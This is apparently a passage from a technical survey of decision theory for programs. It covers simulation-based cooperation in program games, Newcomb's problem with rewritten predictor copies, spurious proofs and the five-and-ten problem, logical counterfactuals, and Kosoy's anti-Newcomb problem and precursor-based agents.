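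Simulation is easier to implement than proof search. Cooper and colleagues add that it works even on programs that are hard to analyse. If an opponent is a large neural network, for example, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its moves, but it can still be run. But simulating an opponent takes at least as long as the opponent takes to choose its move. To find out what DupocBot will do, FairBot has to run DupocBot's entire proof search.

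Like DupocBot, FairBot cooperates even with programs that always cooperate. Filan considers this a flaw, but Oesterheld responds that such a program may be a test if its author understands the game. The author might have chosen at random between it and a second program, which cooperates only with players who cooperate with the first. A player who meets the first program then can't tell whether the game is real or a simulation run by the second.

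### More than two players

With three players, a natural extension of FairBot would simulate both opponents unless its random number is below ε. But each simulation then leads to 2(1 − ε) more on average. If ε is 0.1, that is 1.8, so the average number of simulations grows to about 198 at the ninth level.

Let h be the probability that a run eventually halts. It halts immediately with probability ε. Otherwise, it halts only if both simulations do:

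h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2, the probability of halting is at most ε/(1 − ε). When ε is 0.1, this bound is 1/9, or about 11%. The same thing can happen with two players. If a programmer rewrites FairBot to run its opponent twice, say once to record the move and once to return it, two copies of that version would usually never halt.

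Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent avoids the problem, and is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player either cooperates, giving 1 to everyone, or defects and keeps 2. If every program copies a random other player, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3.

This fails when the punishment has to target the right player. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can cooperate or defect, and player 1 can punish either of them by transferring 3 units of payoff from that player to the other. If player 1 runs player 2's program and sees a defection, player 1 can't tell whom to punish, because player 2 may have started it or may be responding to a defection by player 3.

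### What shared random numbers add

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same endless list of random numbers. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. There are two, so the programs are in round 3 of an imagined repeated game. Each program then reconstructs the earlier rounds:

- For round 1, it runs every program, including itself, on the list that begins with 0.04. These programs make their opening moves at once.
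- For round 2, it runs every program on the list that begins with 0.35. These programs look back at round 1 before they move.

The simulations all stop at the same number, so they can't multiply forever. The program sees everyone's earlier moves and can tell who defected first, but it can't tell whether its own round is the last, because a simulated program has no record of the numbers removed from its list.

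The programs halt with probability 1, but for small ε they repeat the same simulations so often that their average running time is infinite. Storing each result for reuse solves this, because a game with n players has only n different runs per round.

With small enough ε, these programs can sustain any average payoffs the players could achieve together, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit that player to. But the players have to agree on how to use the list. If their values of ε differ, the programs still halt, but they no longer play a single repeated game. Filan points out that the real world has many public sources of random numbers, and players might choose different ones.

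The programs must also avoid private random numbers, because other programs couldn't predict the resulting moves. The programs check only whether a simulation reads such a number, so a program rewritten to read one and ignore it could be punished even though its moves stay the same.

### What simulation cannot sustain without them

Without a shared list, each program uses its own random numbers to simulate everyone. Its simulations are consistent with each other but not with the other players' simulations. Cooper and colleagues show that this mismatch doesn't matter when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

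In other games, the number of times a program simulates its opponent can matter. Suppose that player 1 can keep $3, or send it to player 2, who then receives $6. Player 2's program decides whether to return $4 or keep everything. If player 1 runs that program once and sends the money only if the simulation returns $4, player 2 can profit from a program that chooses at random. A program that keeps everything a quarter of the time earns $2.25 on average, compared with $2 for one that always returns $4. If player 1 runs the program twice and requires it to return $4 both times, the same random program earns only about $1.69. Running it twice is safe if player 2's program simulates nobody, but if both programs simulated each other twice, each simulation could start two more.

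With three players, extra simulations are not always enough. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but a pirate who hires a lawyer alone can't stop a defector.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, based on its own random numbers. Each of the other two programs detects this in at most 3/4 of cases, independently of the other. If they hire a lawyer whenever they detect it, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they defect instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation here without shared random numbers. Exact copies of a program that compares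 texts can sustain it, because each copy can check from the texts alone whether everyone has kept to the agreement.

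## Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs a differently written copy

Two programs can cooperate by running each other, but a player in Newcomb's problem can't learn the prediction by running the predictor. If the predictor runs a copy of the player and the player runs the predictor, neither finishes. Instead, the player has to recognise the copy and then reason about it.

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, treats the whole problem as one program that contains both the player and the predictor. In Python it looks like this, where `agent()` returns 1 to take only the closed box and 2 to take both:

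```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The program `world()` calls `agent()` once to fill the closed box and once to make the actual choice, then returns the player's winnings. It takes no input, so its text alone determines what it returns. Nesov calls this a constant program. The agent can read its own text and that of `world()`, and it tries to maximize the returned number.

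Nesov then changes one name:

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if agent2() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor now runs `agent2()`, which returns the same number as `agent()` but need not resemble it in any other way.

### Looking only for one's own name or text

An agent could handle `world()` without any logic. It replaces every call to `agent()` with 1 and runs the program, then does the same with 2. The results are $1,000,000 and $1,000, so it takes only the closed box.

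In `world2()`, the same method changes only the last line, because `agent2()` has a different name. The agent therefore treats the contents of the closed box as fixed. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains, so the agent takes both. But `agent2()` also returns 2, so the closed box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that looked for its own text instead of its name would make the same mistake if the predictor's copy had one extra comment.

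*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a forum post from 2012, explains the mistake by dividing an agent into modules. A Simulator runs other functions for a limited number of steps. A Correlator looks for proofs that two functions return the same value. An agent without a Correlator treats every function it can't finish running as an unknown number unrelated to its own choice. It can never finish running a copy of itself, however fast its computer is, so it takes both boxes.

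The post identifies this agent with causal decision theory, under which agents consider only what their actions cause. According to the discussion below the post, even this agent takes one box if both calls use the same name. It takes both boxes, as causal decision theory usually recommends, only if the predictor has the same source code under another name, and it then receives $999,000 less.

A third version, `world3(action)`, takes the agent's choice as a parameter, while `agent2()` still makes the prediction. The payoffs are the same. The parameter is meant to help, but it can make things worse by leading the agent to consider only what depends on that parameter. Nesov recommends putting the call to `agent()` back in and working out every dependence from scratch.

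The agent's own text need not appear in the world program. A comment under an earlier post by Slepnev describes a world program that contains `agent1()` and `agent2()`, while the agent knows its own code as `agent3()`. If the agent can prove that all three return the same value, it can choose as before.

### Choosing by proof

That earlier post, Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), gives an algorithm that can do this:

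1. Search for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if `agent()` = a, then `world()` = u".
2. Among all the statements proved, find the one with the largest u.
3. Return the a in that statement.

For the original `world()`, the agent only needs to prove from the program's text that it returns 1,000,000 if `agent()` = 1 and 1,000 if `agent()` = 2. Both proofs are short, and neither requires knowing how `agent()` works. The agent returns 1 because that gives the larger amount.

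The agent always returns 1, so the statement about what happens if it returns 2 has a false premise. In ordinary logic, any "if" statement with a false premise is true, so "If `agent()` = 2, then `world()` = 5,000,000,000" is true as well. Why doesn't the agent prove that statement and take both boxes?

The agent returns the a from the winning statement in step 2, which makes that statement's premise true. If the proof system is sound, `world()` must then return the statement's u. The winning u is at least 1,000,000, because the agent has a proof that taking one box yields that much. `world()` only ever returns 1,000,000 or 1,000, so the winning u is exactly 1,000,000 and the agent has taken one box. If the agent had found a proof that taking both boxes yields five billion, it would have taken both, and the amount returned would have shown the proved statement to be false.

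Always returning 1 would earn the same money here, as a commenter pointed out about a later version of the algorithm. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) replied that his agent works for many different world programs. If someone swapped the meanings of 1 and 2, for example, the agent would return 2.

### A copy with renamed variables

In `world2()` the agent needs one more fact, that `agent()` = `agent2()`. Suppose that `agent2()` is the agent's own code with every variable renamed, and that the names don't clash. The proof could go as follows:

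1. Match each variable in `agent()` with its renamed counterpart in `agent2()`. Both programs start with the same values.
2. If the values match before an instruction, they match after it, because the two instructions differ only in their names.
3. Therefore the values match at the end, and `agent()` = `agent2()`.
4. If `agent()` = 1, then `agent2()` = 1, the closed box is full, and `world2()` = 1,000,000.
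5. If `agent()` = 2, then `agent2()` = 2, the closed box is empty, and `world2()` = 1,000.

The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. It has proved that the two outputs are equal without running either program, so it doesn't matter that the search takes a long time or that running a copy of itself would never end. The proof is even easier if `agent2()` differs only by a comment, since the instructions are the same.

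The proof can fail if the agent gets its own text by quining and the person writing `agent2()` updates the stored copy of that text with the new names. `agent2()` then searches for proofs about `agent2()`, while `agent()` searches for proofs about `agent()`, so matching their instructions no longer shows that they return the same value. Leaving the stored copy unchanged avoids this problem, because both programs then search for proofs about `agent()` and step 2 holds throughout.

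### When the search finds no proof

Suppose instead that someone runs the agent's code through an optimising compiler and gives the predictor the result. The instructions no longer match one by one, so a proof of equality has to explain why each optimisation is harmless. Here are some invented proof lengths for an agent that searches up to 1,000,000 characters:

| Difference between `agent2()` and `agent()` | Shortest proof of equality | Agent takes | Payoff |
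|---|---|---|---|
| An extra comment | 40,000 characters | closed box only | $1,000,000 |
| Renamed variables | 60,000 characters | closed box only | $1,000,000 |
| Optimised by a compiler | 3,000,000 characters | both boxes | $1,000 |

Without the equality, the agent may find no exact value of `world2()` for either choice, and the last row depends on what it does then. Slepnev's 2010 algorithm doesn't cover this case, and his 2011 version has the agent give up. A natural fallback is to compare the minimum payoff each choice guarantees. The closed box contains at least $0, so taking one box guarantees $0 and taking both guarantees $1,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes, and so does the optimised copy.

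A limit of 5,000,000 characters would fix this case, but another rewriting could exceed that limit too. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can recognise every program that returns the same value as the agent. So the agent tolerates only the rewritings it can recognise within its limit. This is much better than tolerating none, but its choice still depends on how the predictor is written, even when the predictor's output is the same.

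### The five-and-ten problem

A search can succeed and still lead the agent to the worse action. This is more worrying than a failed search, which at least does not mislead the agent.

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that handles this badly:

```
def world():
    if agent() == 10:
        return 10
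    if agent() == 5:
        return 5
```

The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if `agent()` = 5, then `world()` = x, and if `agent()` = 10, then `world()` = y", where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Since $10 is better, we would expect it to find no such proof.

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

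1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half has a false premise and is also true.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the proof system can establish this from the two programs' texts.
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. With enough time the agent finds it and takes the $5.

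Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but P is true only because the agent acts on it. More time to think doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

Checking proofs doesn't help either. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that accepts a recommended action only if it comes with a valid proof that no other action is better. Slepnev constructs a proof searcher that always gives this agent a valid proof for the action worth 5, even though another action is worth 10.

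Real agents are never certain what they will do, since their hardware might be faulty, for instance, but this may not solve the problem. Demski and Garrabrant argue that such doubt can make the alternative look bad for irrelevant reasons. An agent that always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits may expect turning right to go badly because it would be broken at the time, which is a bad reason to always turn left.

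Another option is to make the agent try each action at random now and then, but this can teach it the wrong lesson about a predictor. Suppose `agent()` normally takes one box and occasionally takes both at random, while the copy in `agent2()` draws its own random numbers. When the agent takes both, the predictor has nearly always filled the closed box, so the agent learns that taking both pays $1,001,000.

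### How the order of the search changes the choice

Slepnev's 2010 algorithm avoids the five-and-ten mistake as long as its limit is high enough. It collects all the proofs before choosing, so it finds the ordinary proof that taking the $10 bill yields $10, and by the same argument as before it takes that bill. Agents that act on the first proof they find are at risk, because their choices can depend on details of the code that nobody would expect to matter.

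*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes an agent that uses an oracle to learn which statements have proofs. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one that the oracle confirms. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff, breaking ties in favour of the higher-numbered action.

For each action, the agent stores either the true payoff or the first payoff on its list. Benson-Tilsen proves that its choice depends only on these. If we number the $5 bill 1 and the $10 bill 2, and the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, his theorem gives:

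| First payoff tried for the $5 bill | First payoff tried for the $10 bill | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| 0, 5 or 10 | 5 or 10 | $10 |

An agent that tries payoffs in the order 5, 10, 0 for the first bill and 0, 5, 10 for the second takes $5. If a programmer tidies the code by putting both lists in ascending order, it takes $10. Both lists contain the same payoffs before and after the edit.

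Trying shorter proofs first looks like a more principled order. In the simple five-and-ten problem it works, because the ordinary proofs are very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a harder-to-predict version of the same world can make the spurious proof the shorter one. Slepnev's 2012 post shows how this can happen by accident. Suppose a programmer adds a long calculation to the branch for the $10 bill and ignores the result:

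```
def world():
    if agent() == 5:
        return 5
    long_calculation()
    return 10
```

The payoff for each bill is unchanged. But an ordinary proof about the $10 bill now has to show that the calculation finishes, which may take many pages. The spurious proof can skip this step because it shows that the agent never reaches that branch. An agent that prefers short proofs may therefore switch to the $5 bill after an edit to a part of the program it has no reason to care about. If the branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same agent might take the $5 bill for the same bad reason, but nobody would notice because $5 would be the better choice.

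A comment in `world()` is less likely to cause trouble, because both proofs have to refer to the same text and should get longer by about the same amount.

### Taking any action one has proved one will not take

Nesov suggested a remedy that people call playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev's 2011 version of the algorithm puts it first:

1. If there is a proof that `agent()` does not return a, return a immediately.
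2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a u such that "if `agent()` = a, then `world()` = u" has a proof.
3. Return the action with the largest u.

If the agent ever proved that it won't take the $10 bill, it would take the bill, and the proved statement would be false. A sound proof system therefore contains no such proof. This rules out spurious proofs, because they all depend on proving that the agent won't take some action.

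Step 1 also ensures that the agent can prove only one payoff for each action. In Newcomb's problem, it can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000. If it could also prove that taking one box pays $42, it could prove that it doesn't take one box. Step 1 would then make it take one box, which is a contradiction in a sound system. It therefore makes no difference which proof comes first or how long it is.

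This version also uses an oracle, so it has no limit on proof length. In the discussion under the post, Slepnev notes that the agent can still win if someone rewrites the world program, as long as the proof system can show that the two versions are equivalent. This is the broadest tolerance of rewriting so far in Newcomb's problem, but no computer can run the algorithm. A real program has to limit both searches, and the search in step 1 needs the higher limit. Otherwise, a false-looking payoff and the ordinary one could each have a proof short enough for step 2, while the proof that combines them is too long for step 1.

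Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of the kind he studies, playing chicken is the only search strategy that guarantees the best result. His version tries the largest possible payoff first for every action, which has the same effect. He is still dissatisfied with the strategy because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge on purpose, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the strategy if it could edit its own code. The strategy is also hard to adapt to agents that use probabilities instead of proofs.

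### What else changes when a fixed program returns something else

All these agents evaluate what would happen if `agent()` returned 2, even though it returns 1. Its source code determines its output, so this is like asking what would happen if 7 were even. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, and others call them logical counterfactuals. The difficulty is deciding which other facts would change under the supposition.

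A copy with an extra comment should surely change too, and so should `agent2()`. But a program that consists only of the line `return 1` should stay as it is, even though it also returns the same value as `agent()`, so equal output is not enough. The proof-based agent treats a program as changing with it only if it can prove, without knowing its own choice, that the two agree. It can prove this for a renamed copy, but if it plays chicken it can't prove it for `return 1`, because that would mean proving that it won't return 2.

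Rewriting the world program raises the same issue. Suppose we know that `agent()` returns 1 in `world()`, and we add a term that comes to zero:

```
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0) + 5000000 * (agent() - 1)
```

If the agent returns 1, the program still returns 1,000,000. But if the agent returns 2, the program now returns 5,001,000, so an agent that reads the new text will take both boxes. The edit looked harmless only because we checked it using our knowledge of the agent's choice. A constant program returns only one number, so comparing those numbers is a poor test of whether two worlds pose the same problem. A participant in the discussion of Slepnev's 2010 post made this point when someone suggested ignoring how the world program computes its result.

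Garrabrant tried to use proof lengths to identify the right counterfactuals. Roughly, under this rule, Q is what would happen if P were true whenever "if P, then Q" has a much shorter proof than "if P, then not Q". I would be wary of any such rule, since a long calculation in the wrong place changes the lengths. This one fails even for a very short world program. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that chooses between two actions. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that action 1 pays 10.

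The agent can't prove this, so it takes action 2. Most people would say that action 1 would have paid 10, because Peano arithmetic is consistent. But Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then Peano arithmetic is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so there is a proof that action 1 pays 10.
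3. Peano arithmetic can verify that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. It thereby proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

The second step goes backwards, from the action to the search that led to it. We normally hold an action's causes fixed when we ask what a different action would have led to. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes a repaired rule that also uses proof lengths, but an update to the post reports a counterexample to that rule too.

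*Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that such failures are unsurprising. On this view, the five-and-ten problem arises because people use the "if" of logic in place of the "if" of counterfactuals, and it is more surprising that the substitution works as often as it does.

### Two ways to do without logical counterfactuals

In 2020, Jessica Taylor argued that nobody had given a good account of logical counterfactuals and that nobody could, because reasoning about an incoherent world eventually leads to a contradiction. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A, takes action X, and later runs A and finds that it outputs X. The robot would like to believe it could have taken action Y instead, but then A would have had to output something it doesn't output.

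Taylor's first alternative is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can use "if I take Y, then Q" to decide. Afterwards it knows that it took X, and all such statements about Y become trivially true. The proof-based agents above work in roughly this way. Taylor saw two drawbacks: an outsider who already knows what A outputs can't easily judge whether the robot chose well, and spurious proofs remain a threat.

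Abram Demski objected to using the "if" of logic for this. Suppose an agent considers the rule "if I see bad news, I will dance". The rule is true whenever there is no bad news, so supposing it is true can make bad news seem less likely and dancing look like a good policy. Taylor replied that her agent decides whether to dance only after seeing the news, when dancing can no longer make the news seem less likely.

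Demski also raised the Troll Bridge problem, in which a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it because of inconsistent reasoning. The agent proves that crossing leads to disaster, by an argument like the one about Peano arithmetic, so it doesn't cross, even though the bridge is safe. He thought an agent could avoid this by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them from other probabilities. Taylor agreed that the problem affects agents that play chicken, and that nonrealists probably need to play chicken.

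Her second alternative is policy-dependent source code. A policy is a complete rule for what to do after each possible series of observations, and one source code can't produce two policies. If the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy and therefore different source code, say B, so it would never have learned that its code was A. This imagined world is coherent because in it somebody built a different robot.

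In Newcomb's problem, this gives a simple reason why `agent2()` changes with `agent()`. If the player took both boxes, its code would be different, and so would a predictor's copy of that code, regardless of spacing or variable names. Taylor added that spurious proofs are no longer a problem. If the robot took the $10, its code wouldn't be A, so a proof that A takes the $5 bill doesn't show what would happen in that case, and the agent doesn't need to play chicken.

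Demski suspected that this only moves the contradictions elsewhere, for example to the programmers, who in fact wrote A. Taylor answered that supposing the code is B also means supposing a different past, in which the programmers wrote B and something earlier was different too, perhaps the initial conditions or a random event.

That answer led to Demski's main worry, that these other worlds might be too different from ours to guide a choice. For example, a robot might have chosen between left and right many times and found that left always pays $10 and right pays $5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a robot that goes right despite this experience. Such robots might exist mostly in unusual worlds where right pays $100. The robot would then go right, and would keep making this mistake however much it learned.

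Taylor thought logical counterfactuals fared worse. They require the robot to imagine that code which always picks the best option goes right, even though left is obviously better. It is easier to believe that a robot that goes right has some other goal or isn't a perfect optimiser. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange, but still expected his objection to defeat it.

Another commenter proposed keeping the imagined world as close to ours as possible, so that the robot's code would be the same as A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one version of her idea, but pointed out that something must still have caused the programmers to write the exception. She warned that in a problem like Troll Bridge, an agent could do worse because its code has special cases.

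Taylor later modelled the five-and-ten problem in linear logic, in which a proof can use up an assumption. Taking either bill uses up the state "at the start", so the robot can take the $5 or the $10 in a proof, but not both. The robot can compare the two proofs before it acts, and it may use the fact that its code is A only after it has taken a bill. This model made her more favourable to nonrealism again, though still not confident. She had become more worried about policy-dependent source code, because it requires a collection of possible universes, whereas the original problem had only one.

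## A predictor that simulates a fixed procedure instead of the player

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the player's own code or a rewritten version of it. Suppose instead that the predictor runs the same fixed program whoever is playing. A player that happens to use that program finds its own code inside the predictor and may conclude that its choice determines whether the closed box is filled. Agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT) reach this conclusion, take only the closed box, and earn $1,000 less than players who take both.

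### How UDT finds the agent in the world

Wei Dai first described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). His agent knows its own source code S and chooses what S returns for a given input. The choice affects every program that calls S with that input. It also affects programs that call something logically tied to S, such as a subroutine that always returns the same output as S, or only the first bit of that output.

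Vanessa Kosoy later wrote the version that chooses a whole rule at once as a single formula:

A(i) = f\*(i), where f\* is the rule f with the highest E[U() | A(j) = f(j) for every j]

- A is the agent, and i is the input it has received.
- f is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input j.
- U is the world program, which takes no input and returns the agent's payoff.
- E is the expected payoff, supposing that the statement after the bar is true. The agent can't run every program to the end, so E averages over its uncertainty about what they return.

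McAllister does not specify how the agent works out the effects of following a rule. In Kosoy's formula, following a rule means being a program A that returns what the rule prescribes for every input.

The A after the bar stands for the agent's own text, which it gets by quining. Nothing else in the formula identifies the agent, such as its hardware, location or author. The agent therefore assumes it controls every part of the world that depends on what this text returns. If someone on another planet ran the same code, the agent would count that program's output as its own choice.

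### The anti-Newcomb problem

Kosoy posed the anti-Newcomb problem on the forum LessWrong in March 2015, under the user name Squark. The predictor works out what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, regardless of the player's own code, and fills the closed box only if that agent would take the closed box alone.

| The simulated agent takes | Player takes only the closed box | Player takes both boxes |
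|---|---|---|
| **Only the closed box** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Both boxes** | $0 | $1,000 |

A UDT player treats the simulated agent's choice as its own, so it takes only the closed box, as in Newcomb's problem, and gets $1,000,000. The simulated agent reasons the same way, so the closed box is full for every player. A player who follows causal decision theory takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

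Kosoy was bothered that a UDT agent facing this problem would choose to rewrite itself as some other kind of agent if it could. She did not see the problem as an argument for causal decision theory.

*Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012) had already described almost the same problem for timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky's theory, which also links an agent's choice to other instances of its reasoning. In that version, the predictor announces beforehand that it has simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. The transparent box can hold any amount up to $1,000,000, so a player with a different theory can win up to twice as much as the TDT player. The 2012 post's author pointed out the overlap under Kosoy's post, and Kosoy added a note saying that the problem had already appeared.

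### Locating an agent by its origin

Kosoy thinks an agent needs more information than its source code to locate itself. Someone who builds an AI knows where it is, for example inside a particular robot, so on this view there is no reason to let the AI believe it might be something else just because the other thing has the same code.

She proposes that the agent use its origin instead. The precursor, P, is whatever wrote the agent, such as a programmer or the agent itself before its last self-edit. The agent, called the successor, asks what would have happened if P had written a different program. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor would still have simulated the same UDT agent and filled the closed box, so P does best to write a program that takes both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor copies whatever P writes, so P should write a program that takes only the closed box.

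Dai had a similar idea in 2009, in a comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory*. In his example, two people each design an AI, and the AIs play the Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's code. Dai thought that two people in that position could reasonably defect, and would then want their AIs to defect too, even if under UDT the AIs would cooperate. To avoid writing an exception into the theory, he suggested that the AI imagine its creator had time to write down the best output for every possible input in a giant table, and then look up the entry for the input it received.

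### What the agent supposes about its precursor

Kosoy tried several ways to make this precise. In each, the agent looks for the option with the highest expected payoff, E[U() | …], conditional on a supposition about P(), the program that P writes.

| Version | The agent compares | It supposes that |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | rules f | P()(j) = f(j) for every input j |
| Lookup table | rules f | P() = LUT(f) |
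| Any program | programs π | P() = π |
| Timed program | programs π | P() = S(T₁, π) |
| Single reply | outputs o | P() is in the set F(i, o) |
| Single reply with own code | outputs o | P() = F̂(i, o, A) |

In the first four versions, the agent then applies the winning rule or program to its input i. In the last two, it returns the winning output.

The behaviour version changes the UDT formula as little as possible. P()(j) is what the written program returns for input j. The agent's own text no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the agent doesn't need a quine. This version can fail when the predictor simulates an agent that also uses it. Kosoy wants the player to take both boxes, because nothing P writes affects the simulation. But an agent with enough computing power may suspect that P wrote an agent like itself. It then considers the simulated agent more likely to take only the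 closed box if P's program does, and for some settings the player takes only the closed box.

If the simulated agent has the same settings, the closed box is full and the player leaves with $1,000,000. By Kosoy's standard this is still a mistake, since P could have had $1,001,000 by writing a program that takes both boxes.

LUT(f) is a program that lists an output for each input and looks up the one it needs. Because a table doesn't reason, the agent can suppose that P wrote one without inferring anything about what reasoning programs do, which removes the unwanted link. But the tables are impractically large, with about 10^30 rows each for 100-bit inputs. Ordinary UDT has the same problem, because it also compares rules that cover every input.

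The agent could consider all programs instead of tables. But the best program might be one that follows this same procedure, which would start its own search for the best program, and so on without end. So Kosoy adds a time limit. The agent spends a period T₁ on the search and the remaining time running the winner. It evaluates each candidate π as S(T₁, π), a program that waits for T₁ and then runs π, so π has exactly as much time in the evaluation as the real agent will have left. But the agent ignores its actual input throughout the search.

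In the single-reply version, the agent considers only the input it receives. F(i, o) is the set of programs that begin with the instruction "if the input is i, return o and stop". Kosoy accepts that such an agent fails many problems, because it doesn't choose replies to other inputs. For example, Dai's two numbered copies get $10 each if they pick different letters, but they could easily both pick A.

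The last version uses quining again. F̂(i, o, A) is the agent's own text with that instruction in front. Copy 1 now supposes that P wrote "if the input is 1, pick A" followed by the agent's actual code, so it can work out what copy 2 would do with that code. Kosoy hoped that instances with the same goals would coordinate this way without comparing whole rules.

An agent that can't read its own code could use the lookup table, the timed program or the single reply. It would still need a formal description of its precursor, and no programmer can realistically write one of herself. Kosoy planned to use the agent's hardware instead, by averaging over all physical theories that contain a formal description of it. Dai, who suspected that quining was a stopgap, considered having the agent count anything that shares its experiences and memories as itself. Someone objected that one of two people with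 identical memories might have hidden software that makes him defect.

Kosoy later decided that people's ignorance of their own code was no real obstacle, because a person can follow a written procedure that quines its own text without knowing anything about their brain's code.

### What a comment changes

There are countless ways to write a UDT or TDT agent, so a predictor who announces that it simulated one has not said which text it ran. In the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a participant imagined two programs, Alice and Bob, that differ only in a comment giving their names. Suppose that each knows its current text, and that the predictor publishes the text it runs. In each row below, Alice and Bob both use the method named on the left:

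| How the player locates itself | Predictor always runs Alice, and Alice plays | Predictor always runs Alice, and Bob plays | Predictor runs Bob without his comment, and Bob plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact text** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| **Proven equality** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Origin** | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the agents compare source code by exact text, Alice finds her own code in the predictor and takes only the closed box. Bob finds code that differs from his, works out what Alice did and takes both boxes, which gets him $1,000 more than if he had ignored the comment in his code. If the predictor had run Bob's code instead, Alice would have gained. Neither agent does worse in either case than by ignoring the comment.

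The last column shows the risk when the predictor copies whoever is playing but first strips out comments. It doesn't change the string that stores Bob's source code, so the stripped program still reconstructs Bob's full text. The stripped program therefore doesn't recognise itself in the predictor and takes both boxes. Bob does the same and finds the closed box empty. He loses $999,000 compared with ignoring the comment, so the extra $1,000 is worth pursuing only if predictors of the fixed kind are at least 999 times as common.

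Agents that rely on proof get $1,000,000 in every case if they find the proof, which is harder when the stored copies differ. The same holds for larger rewrites. One participant considered a TDT agent that first converts all dollar amounts to yen, and thought it should be able to prove that it is equivalent to the simulated agent and so would gain nothing from the difference.

For agents that go by origin, the comment is irrelevant. Alice and Bob both take both boxes from the fixed predictor, because their precursors don't influence it. The simulated Alice also takes both, so the closed box is empty. Against the last predictor, Alice and Bob would both take only the closed box. Even the version that uses the agent's own code should be unaffected by the comment, since the same comment appears in every program it compares.

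The participant who invented Alice and Bob argued that Bob could collect the extra $1,000 and still recognise Alice as his equal. Bob should ask whether Alice runs the same algorithm and also whether she faces the same situation. Their situations differ because Alice's predictor ran her exact text and Bob's ran somebody else's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, each faces an opponent who is identical except for a comment, so they reason alike and cooperate. Bob would also pass the test in the last column if he knew how that predictor worked, because the stripped copy has the same information.

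An agent like this can use the comment as a clue about who was simulated only if the predictor reveals enough. If Bob learns only that the predictor ran some TDT agent, he might be the simulation himself, so he should take just the closed box. *Problematic Problems for TDT* raises the concern that agents who distinguish themselves from near-copies would cooperate only with exact clones, as CliqueBot does, and leaves open whether this design avoids that.

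Kosoy has since made a similar suggestion about infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory she and Alexander Appel published in late 2021. Episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022) connects it with naturalised induction, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world it is part of. The theory relies on quining, and a procedure can have more than one quine. Kosoy thinks that one quine loses to causal decision theory in the anti-Newcomb problem, but that another might do as well as causal decision theory. Alice and Bob seem to be a simple example.

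### Whether the problem is rigged

Kosoy's predictor singles out UDT, but the payoff depends only on which boxes the player takes, so the problem is still decision-determined. In the discussion of *Problematic Problems for TDT*, one participant thought this definition of fairness misses something, because every agent except the TDT agent knows it is not in the simulation. It knows this from the theory it follows, not from its choices.

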